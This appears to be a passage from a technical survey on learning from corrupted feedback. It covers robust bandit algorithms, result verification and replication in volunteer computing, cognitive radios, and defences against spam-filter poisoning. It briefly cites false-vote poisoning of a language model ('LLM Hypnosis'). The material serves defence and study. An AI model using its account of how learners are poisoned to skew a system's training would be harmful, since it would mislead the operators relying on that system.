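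Tsallis-INF sacrifices little performance when nobody corrupts the feedback. Its guaranteed regret is within a factor of 2 of the best possible in long runs with small gaps between arms and average losses near one half. In simulations with such losses, it did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB and Exp3. The proof assumes a single best arm before corruption, though Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that ties for the best arm do no harm.

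### SAMBA, a simpler algorithm

Tsallis-INF must solve a small optimisation problem in every round. Liu and colleagues show that SAMBA, an existing algorithm that needs only a few additions and multiplications, also withstands corruption. SAMBA stores a probability for each arm and calls the arm with the highest probability the leader. Its updates depend on the reward R, a fixed step size α and the current probability p of the arm being updated. If it draws an arm other than the leader, it raises that arm's probability by αpR. If it draws the leader, it lowers every other arm's probability by αp²R divided by the leader's probability.

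For example, let α be 0.2. A click on a banner with probability 0.1 raises its probability to 0.12. A click on a leader with probability 0.8 lowers the other banner's probability from 0.1 to 0.0975. The learner keeps no averages, so a false score affects later choices only through the current probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that the learner undoes the effect in a number of rounds proportional to the size of the change.

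SAMBA's regret is of order (K log T + C)/Δ, without knowledge of C. The SAMBA paper calls this asymptotically optimal, but the corruption term is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/Δ. For the shop, whose two best banners have click rates of 10 and 8 per cent, that factor is 50. The guarantee also requires α to be below the gap divided by the second-best arm's average, here 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. If the second banner's rate were 9.9 per cent, α would have to be below about 0.01. The designer therefore doesn't need to know C, but choosing α to meet this condition requires information about the click rates, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

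### Why strong attackers need a different answer

The guarantees for the layered method, BARBAR, Tsallis-INF and SAMBA all assume a weak attacker, who cannot predict the random choices that protect the learner. A strong attacker sees those choices before corrupting the feedback. In the layered method, for instance, once the fast layer has dropped an arm, any later pick of that arm usually comes from a slower layer. A strong attacker can use the whole corruption budget on these rare rounds, which leaves the slower layer unprotected.

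The two attackers' corruption totals also differ, because a weak attacker's planned changes count even in rounds when they have no effect. An attack on UCB with a corruption total of 138 for a strong attacker would have a total of more than 100,000 for a weak one. A guarantee that regret is at most on the order of C then gives no useful bound, since the learner can't lose more than 100,000 anyway.

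The enlarged confidence term is enough when C is known, but when C is unknown, even the best possible guarantee is much weaker. The earlier results on bandit attacks showed that a strong attacker with a budget of the order of a learner's normal regret can make its regret grow in proportion to T. Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^a + C^b for every C. An attacker with a budget of order T^a can push regret to order T, so C^b must be at least of order T when C is of order T^a, which requires b to be at least 1/a. If the algorithm's normal regret is of order √T, its guarantee must therefore include a term of at least order C². If its normal regret is of order log T, no fixed power of C is large enough.

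Their algorithm for unknown C nearly achieves the first of these limits. It eliminates arms in phases that double in length, while the corruption it allows for is capped at first and then halves each phase. Early phases are cautious, but later ones may allow for too little corruption and drop the best arm. By then each phase is long, so the attacker can only make the learner settle for an arm that is nearly as good. The regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

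With two arms and a million rounds, the learner may lose about √(KT) ≈ 1,400 even without an attack. If the learner doesn't know the attacker's limit C, corruption of 138 adds about 38,000 to the bound, and corruption of about 700 raises it to a million, which makes it useless. Knowing C reduces the amount added by corruption of 138 to only about 280. These figures ignore constants.

Wang and colleagues also propose running about 20 copies, with assumed limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and using another bandit algorithm to choose among them. One version has regret of order √(KC) · T^(2/3). Ignoring K and constants, this is better than the phased method over a million rounds once C exceeds roughly 460.

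The table compares the bounds on true regret. G is the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, where Δ is each arm's gap. Elsewhere, Δ is the smallest gap.

| Method | Needs to know C | Attacker | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with enlarged terms | yes | strong | G log T + KC |
| Layered elimination | no | weak | G(1 + KC) log² T |
| BARBAR | no | weak | G log² T + KC |
| Tsallis-INF | no | weak | (K log T)/Δ + C |
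| SAMBA | no, but needs a limit on the gap | weak | (K log T + C)/Δ |
| Phased elimination | no | strong | √(KT) + KC², times logarithms |

### Linear and contextual problems

When a learner predicts scores from shared features, an attacker can change the estimated feature weights more by corrupting the score of an unusual option, because the learner has little other evidence about that option's features. The algorithm in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* therefore gives less weight to observations of options whose scores the learner was uncertain about.

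In a simple form of this rule, an observation with uncertainty u gets the weight

min(1, α/u)

for some threshold α. If α is 0.1, an observation with an uncertainty of 1 counts a tenth, and one with an uncertainty of 0.05 counts in full. Weight times uncertainty never exceeds 0.1, so corruption totalling C shifts any prediction by at most 0.1C times that prediction's own uncertainty. The learner adds this amount to its bonus. The price is that it learns more slowly about unfamiliar options, since it needs ten honest scores to gain as much as one would otherwise have taught it.

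This weighting gives the method the bound mentioned earlier, of order d√T + dC for d features, even against a strong attacker. According to Di and Gu, an earlier method based on elimination had a corruption term of d^(3/2) · C. With 25 features, each unit of corruption can therefore add 25 to the regret instead of 125. No algorithm can do better than order dC against a strong attacker, because d independent arms are a special case with one feature per arm. Against a weak attacker, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced the term to √d · C, which would be 5 per unit with 25 features.

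Those strong-attacker results assume that the true weights stay fixed. Di and Gu's 2026 paper allows an opponent to change the weights in every round while a strong attacker also corrupts the scores. To stop the attacker from exploiting rare actions, their estimator limits how strongly a false score can affect each action's estimate, and the limit doesn't depend on how rarely the learner picks that action.

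The resulting regret is again of the order of d√T + dC, compared with √(d³T) + dC before. For 25 features and a million rounds, the part that doesn't depend on C falls from 125,000 to 25,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This settles how little regret is possible, but the algorithm is hard to use in practice. For a continuous range of actions, it has to work on a grid whose size grows exponentially with d. It also has to know C.

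An algorithm may need to be fair as well as have low regret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms that divide attention among sellers or video makers. Their fairness rule lets the platform favour one seller over another only if that seller's expected reward really is higher for the same kind of visitor. If two sellers are equally good, an attacker can make one look slightly better and win nearly all the displays. The platform loses no reward, so the attack can't be detected from its regret. Zhang and Wang prove that a corruption budget that hardly grows with T can cause unfair choices in a fixed share of all rounds without changing the order of regret.

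Their defence gives the sellers equal chances until the difference between them is too large for noise and the assumed corruption to explain. For linear rewards, its regret is of order log² T + C, which they prove is the best possible for a fair learner. Without the fairness rule or corruption, regret is usually of order log T. Over a million rounds, the extra factor of log T is about 14, so fairness adds more regret than protection from a small amount of corruption does.

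### Comparisons between pairs

Some learners never receive a score for a single option. They present two and learn only which one won, much like the comparisons that train reward models. In a common version of this problem, called duelling bandits, each arm has a hidden utility between 0 and 1, and arm A beats arm B with probability

(1 + u_A − u_B) / 2

An arm with a utility of 0.6 therefore beats one with 0.4 in 60 per cent of comparisons.

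A method called sparring runs two copies of a bandit algorithm, each of which chooses one arm of the pair. A copy records a loss of 0 if its arm wins and 1 if it loses. The difficulty is that an arm's results depend on what the other copy picks. The two arms above win 70 and 60 per cent of the time against an arm with a utility of 0.2, but 40 and 30 per cent against one with a utility of 0.8, although the gap between them is 10 percentage points in both cases.

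UCB and Thompson sampling are designed for arms with fixed averages, and Zimmert and Seldin built environments with moving averages in which the regret of both grew almost in proportion to T. Tsallis-INF depends only on the gaps between the averages, so two copies of it can be used for duelling bandits, with each copy picking one of the two arms to compare. This method, called sparring, achieves regret of the best possible order, both when utilities are fixed and when an opponent changes them. The same analysis should extend to a limited number of reversed comparison results, because each reversal changes one loss for each copy, but it would cover only a weak attacker. For strong attackers, Di and Gu cite a 2025 extension of uncertainty weighting to duelling bandits.

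### Learners that share data

Learners facing the same arms can learn faster by sharing results, but one corrupted learner can then mislead the others. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) adapts BARBAR to a network of such learners, called agents. At the end of each epoch, every agent sends its neighbours its total reward and planned number of picks for each arm. For each arm, the recipient calculates an average reward from each report, discards the highest and lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest.

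Suppose a shop combines five reports on a banner's click rate and wants to tolerate one corrupted report. If the reports are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 90 per cent, the shop discards the lowest and highest and averages the rest, which gives 10.3 per cent. A more careful attacker might report 11 instead of 90, but any false report that survives the trimming lies within the range of the honest ones.

Let α be the share of corrupted neighbours that the designer wants to tolerate, which must be below one half. If the true share is at most α, the regret bound has no corruption term, however large the false scores are. The bound also holds for Byzantine agents, which can send different false reports to different neighbours. If a weak attacker corrupts the rewards of a larger share, each agent's regret rises by an amount of order C/v, where C is the total corruption across all agents and v is the size of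 the smallest neighbourhood.

Tolerating corruption weakens the bound even if every agent is honest. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.7 for α = 0.2 and 5 for α = 0.4. Its main term is of order log² T / v, while an agent learning alone can achieve order log T. Over 100,000 rounds with α = 0.2, an agent would need a neighbourhood of about 19 for the shared bound to be better, ignoring constants. Small groups may therefore gain little from robust sharing, at least as far as the theory can guarantee.

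Sharing protects less when some arms are available to only a few agents. *Multi-agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that corruption then adds at most order (L/L_min) · C to the agents' combined regret, where L is the number of agents, L_min is the smallest number that share access to an arm, and C is the amount of corruption. If twenty shops cooperate but only two can show a certain banner, each unit of corruption can add about 10 to their combined regret, compared with about 1 if all twenty could show every banner.

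## Checking the feedback: verification, replication and trusted sources

No robust algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of C, the amount of corruption, so an attacker who can falsify every score defeats all of them. A learner can sometimes avoid this limit by obtaining true scores or comparing several sources, but this requires audits, repeated work or discarding data.

### Buying true scores

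Rangi studies a learner that can, in any round, spend extra resources to see the true reward of the arm it picked. For example, the shop might send some clicks over a separate secure connection, or have an employee check the original server log. In rounds the learner doesn't check, the attacker can report any valid reward.

The simplest method, Secure-ETC (for "explore then commit"), works as follows:

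1. The learner tries the arms and verifies every reward.
2. It continues until the probability of naming the wrong arm as best is at most 1/T.
3. It picks the chosen arm in all remaining rounds and ignores the scores.

The attacker can't influence the first phase because every score is true, and can't influence the second because the learner no longer uses scores. A wrong choice could increase the regret by as much as T, but its probability is at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

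The number of rewards the learner has to verify is of the order of log T times the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse arms, where Δ is each arm's gap. Its regret is of the order of log T times the sum of 1/Δ, the same as for a good algorithm without an attacker. For the shop, with gaps of 0.02 and 0.05 and a million visitors, this gives about 40,000 verified visits and 970 lost clicks, ignoring constants. With 100 million visitors, it needs only about 53,000 verified visits, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Smaller gaps take more verified visits to detect, so the shop can't fix the number in advance without knowing the gaps.

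Rangi also proves that a learner needs at least order log T checks to guarantee regret of order log T against every attack. Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the end of the run, so Rangi proposes a second algorithm, Secure-UCB, which mixes verified exploration with ordinary choices. Its regret and its number of checks are both of order log T.

Because Secure-ETC ignores the scores after the first phase, it goes on showing banner A even if the banner loses its appeal when the season ends. Verification also protects only the path from the measurement to the learner. It doesn't stop click fraud, because an audit would confirm that the bots' views took place.

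### When the learner can afford only a few checks

Suppose the learner can verify at most B rewards and the attacker can falsify all the others. Rangi proves that for some set of arms, the learner's expected regret is then at least of the order of

T · √(K/B)

With three banners, a million visitors and 3,000 checks, the worst-case loss is about 32,000 clicks, ignoring a constant factor. With 1,000 true scores per banner, the algorithm can't reliably distinguish click rates that differ by less than about 3 percentage points, and in the worst case the rates differ by about that much. Quadrupling the number of checks only halves the loss. If each check counts as much as a lost click, the worst-case total of checks and lost clicks is at least of the order of T^(2/3), where T is the number of visitors, or 10,000 for a million visitors.

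The learner can do better if the attacker also has a limited budget, C. Secure-BARBAR adds verification to BARBAR, the algorithm that gives discredited arms another chance. It verifies the first B/K picks of each arm and keeps their average as a reference. Later it uses unverified scores too, but doesn't let an arm's average move further from the reference than

D/16 + √(ln(2/β) / 2n)

Here D is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch, n is its number of verified rewards and β is the permitted probability of error. Suppose the shop has verified 10,000 displays of A and found a click rate of 10 per cent. With D = 0.16 and β = 0.05, the permitted distance is about 2.4 percentage points. If an attacker pushes A's reported rate down to 3 per cent, the shop treats it as 7.6 per cent.

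Corruption by a weak attacker then adds to regret at most the order of K times the smaller of the attacker's budget C and T/√(B/K), ignoring logarithms. With a million visitors and 10,000 checks per banner, T/√(B/K) is 10,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only if the attacker's budget exceeds 10,000. Including the logarithms would raise that threshold considerably. An attacker can also keep the false averages within the permitted distance, where the reference has no effect. Rangi outlines a similar method for strong attackers, but it works only if the learner knows C.

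### Rechecking the results that enter a population

Sometimes the only way to verify a score is to calculate it again. *Evolving N-Body Simulations to Determine the Origin and Structure* (Desell, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2011) describes an evolutionary search, run on the volunteer project MilkyWay@Home, to reconstruct a dwarf galaxy that the Milky Way had pulled apart. To score a candidate, a volunteer's computer simulated the break-up and the project compared the resulting stream of stars with observations. A simulation with 32,000 particles took 15 hours on average, and a search typically needed at least 30,000 simulations. Running each simulation twice would have added at least 450,000 hours of computing.

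The project avoided most of this work by checking mainly the results that could mislead the search. The server first sends each candidate to one computer, and the search discards the candidate if its reported fitness is too low to enter the population. Otherwise the candidate will produce offspring, so the server sends copies to other computers and looks for a matching result. Travis (2010), explaining the policy for the project in *How the new validator works*, estimates that probably fewer than 5 per cent of results improve the population once a search settles down.

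OpenMOLE is a program for exploring simulation models. *Stochasticity Management*, part of its documentation, treats overvalued solutions as a greater problem than undervalued ones, even when the errors arise by chance. This is because a search that undervalues a good solution may try a very similar one later.

MilkyWay@Home had two ways of handling a promising result while it waited for confirmation. Under pessimistic validation, the search bred only from confirmed candidates, so a good one had to wait until another volunteer finished the same simulation. Under optimistic validation, the search bred from the candidate immediately and removed it if the check failed. A candidate with a false score could then produce offspring until it was removed, which mainly wasted computing. The project tried both on live searches, which Travis (2010) announced in *new searches testing different validation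 types*, and the Astroinformatics Group's *DAIS 2010 paper* describes the project's validation as usually optimistic. In 2009 tests, the project checked fewer than 30 per cent of results without making the search perform worse.

However, this policy made it easy for volunteers to cheat for credit by inventing poor fitness scores, which the server accepted unchecked because they didn't improve the population. In April 2010 the project therefore began checking half of these results at random. Travis (2010) reported in *adaptive validation* that the project switched that October to checking each computer according to its record. According to Desell and colleagues, the server gives each computer an error rate, initially 0.1, and uses it as the probability of checking a result that doesn't improve the population. Each confirmed result multiplies the rate by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.1, and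 each false one adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

If a volunteer fakes every result, this rule leads the server to start checking all of them after about 28 results on average. By then, about 19 fakes have earned credit without a check. A volunteer who fakes only one result in twenty stays close to the minimum checking rate, and more than four fifths of the fakes go undetected. Most volunteers are honest, and the server has to repeat only a small share of their simulations. If 5 per cent of results improve the population and the server checks a tenth of the others, it repeats 14.5 per cent of the simulations. For the search above, that takes about 65,000 hours, compared with 450,000 to repeat them all.

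An attacker could harm the search by reporting false low scores for good candidates, since the server rarely checks low scores. But the server decides which computer receives which candidate, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the computers can hide only about a tenth of the improvements. This slows the search but doesn't let the attacker choose its direction.

Comparing results also caused practical problems. In *Disecting the new validator* (The Gas Giant, 2010), a discussion on the project's forum, volunteers described the first days of the stricter checks. The project at first required three results that agreed to about ten decimal places, but soon reduced the number to two because its database couldn't keep up. The comparison also rejected work from honest volunteers, because some newer graphics cards produced slightly different numbers from older ones. One volunteer counted 160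 invalid results and 300 valid ones, and another decided to stop taking new work until the project needed it. A looser comparison would have accepted more of their results, but also more false ones that were nearly right.

### How many false results replication lets through

Suppose a tenth of all computers always lie, and the server assigns copies of each task at random. In the worst case, all the liars return the same false result. A majority vote among three copies then accepts a false result with probability

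3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Rule | False results accepted | No decision | Average copies per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10 per cent | never | 1 |
| Two copies that must agree | 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 2 |
| Two copies, and a third if they disagree | 2.8 per cent | never | 2.18 |
| Majority of three copies | 2.8 per cent | never | 3 |
| Three copies that must all agree | 0.1 per cent | 27 per cent | 3 |

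Sending each task to two computers and requiring their results to match lets fewer false results through than taking the majority of three, because one honest computer is enough to block a false result. However, the server then has to discard or repeat nearly a fifth of the tasks. Sending a third copy only when the first two results disagree gives the same protection as always sending three, and takes little more computation than sending two.

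Liars who act independently rarely invent the same number, so the true error rates are normally much lower. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) cites an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 for BOINC, the platform on which MilkyWay@Home runs, when it requires two matching results.

Colluding computers remove this protection, because they can agree on a false number in advance. They can also wait until they hold a majority of the copies and otherwise tell the truth. Silaghi and colleagues compare both kinds of liar. Let f be the share of dishonest computers and s the probability that one of them tries to lie. If they act independently, a vote among three accepts a false result with probability

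3(fs)²(1 − fs) + (fs)³

If they collude, one computer's decision to lie is enough for the others to join in, and the probability becomes

3f²(1 − f)(1 − (1 − s)²) + f³(1 − (1 − s)³)

With f = 0.035 and s = 0.0335, liars who act independently get about 4 false results in a million accepted, and those who collude get about 240. Silaghi and colleagues took this value of s from the worst tenth of the error-prone computers in an earlier study of real machines.

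Collusion also makes it harder to identify the liars. If a tenth of computers always lie, and do so independently, 27 per cent of three-computer votes contain a disagreement. If they collude and lie only when they hold a majority, the figure falls to 2.7 per cent, and the honest computer is outvoted each time. A server that judges computers by how often they are outvoted would penalise the honest ones. If the server sends only two copies of a task at first, colluders who receive both can return the same false answer without causing a disagreement.

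The calculations so far assume that f stays small. It can become large in a Sybil attack, in which one person registers many identities or takes over many computers with a virus. If the attacker controls 30 per cent of the computers, they can win up to 22 per cent of votes among three. At 60 per cent they can win 65 per cent, so replication is then worse than relying on a single copy.

Silaghi and colleagues propose that the server send three copies of each task and postpone its decisions until it has collected many votes. It first looks for computers whose errors fit a pattern of independent lying. If a computer outside that group loses a vote, the winners may be colluders, and the server requests more copies of that task. This worked quite well in simulations, as long as honest computers formed a majority. The method assumes that colluders don't know about it and try only to beat the vote.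 An evolutionary search would also have to wait longer for confirmed parents, or breed for longer from unconfirmed ones.

The server could instead use spot-checking, which means sending out tasks whose answers it already knows and excluding any computer that gets them wrong. A colluder that lies only alongside partners passes this test if the server sends the task to it alone. Excluding every computer that makes a mistake also wastes capacity. In the study of real machines, 35 per cent produced at least one error, and excluding them all could have removed up to 40 per cent of the computing power.

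### Expiring beliefs and trusted training periods

A cognitive radio measures its own link, and it can't later repeat the measurement under exactly the same conditions. For radios that keep learning, Clancy and Goergen recommend moving averages, which gradually reduce the influence of old scores. A common version is

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × new score

where a larger a makes the radio forget faster. Suppose a setting truly scores 8, but jamming has lowered its average to 4. After the jamming stops, a radio with a = 0.1 needs 22 honest scores to bring the average back to 7.6. With a = 0.01, it needs 230.

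Forgetting quickly also makes the next attack easier. If jammed trials score 0, it takes seven of them to pull an average of 8 below 4 when a = 0.1, compared with 69 when a = 0.01. The shorter memory also makes the radio more sensitive to ordinary noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.23 when a = 0.1 and 0.07 when a = 0.01.

A setting's moving average changes only when the radio tries that setting again. If the radio retries each of nine rejected settings once every hundred rounds, it spends 9 per cent of its time on settings that are probably worse.

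Where constant relearning is impractical, Clancy and Goergen want radios to learn only in a controlled environment, where outside auditors make sure that no hostile signals are present. Like Secure-ETC, such a radio learns from trusted scores and then stops. An attacker who arrives later can't change its beliefs, but the radio also can't adapt to new buildings or new sources of interference. This approach therefore suits places where conditions seldom change, and expiring beliefs are more suitable where change is frequent. The auditors must also be able to recognise a hostile signal, which is difficult if the attacker has designed it to evade the usual sensors.

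Clancy and Goergen also suggest giving radios "common sense" in the form of rules that reject implausible beliefs, but they point out that such rules are hard to write. For example, a radio might learn that a wider channel carries less data, which contradicts basic communication theory. An attacker could have caused this belief, but so could an overlap between the wider channel and a neighbour's signal. In the second case, the belief is useful and the rule would delete it.

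Radios in a network can compare what they have learned. Under a cautious version of the IEEE 802.22 standard for sharing television frequencies, every device changes channel as soon as one of them detects a television signal. An attacker who imitates that signal near a single device can therefore make the whole network change channel. If the devices vote instead, the attacker has to deceive more than half of them. However, Clancy and Goergen warn that when devices learn as a group, an attacker who influences a few of them may be able to change the decision of the whole group, including devices that never received a false signal.

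### Limiting what each source can contribute

Ratings and user reports are harder to check than calculations. Honest people disagree, so a mismatch between their answers doesn't prove corruption, and there is often no true score to check the answers against. Operators therefore limit how much influence each source has.

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or not spam. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google observed at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report how much the campaigns changed the filter, but recommends several safeguards for systems that learn from users.

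One defence is to limit how many examples each user can contribute, or to give each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then count as about 7.5 full reports. But a thousand accounts with one report each still count as 1,000, so the attacker's main cost becomes acquiring accounts. Bursztein describes widespread rate limiting as a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. Identity checks raise the price of an account but don't stop real people from selling their opinions, as the paid reviewers on Amazon did.

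Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1 per cent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless. A limit on each account therefore protects a learner only if it keeps the share of the data from all the attacker's accounts combined below what the learning method can withstand.

Bursztein also recommends testing each newly trained filter before deploying it. The operator can run the old and new filters on the same messages and investigate when they disagree unusually often. A patient attacker might respond by shifting the filter slightly at each update. If the operator accepts updates that change up to 1 per cent of decisions, twenty updates could together change almost 20 per cent. Comparing the new filter with a much older one would reveal this, but it would also raise an alarm when spam itself had changed.

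It helps to keep a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly. This test can catch broad damage but may miss a narrowly targeted attack, such as the false votes in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Attackers also use feedback to damage other people's products. In 2017 users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. A limit of one rating per account does little against a crowd, because each person needs to rate only once. Bursztein advises operators to assess whether such feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before letting it trigger a penalty.

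Operators should not assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback paid for it. Google saw many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get an innocent user penalised. If a shop automatically removed any product with suspicious five-star reviews, a seller could get a rival's product removed by buying such reviews for it.
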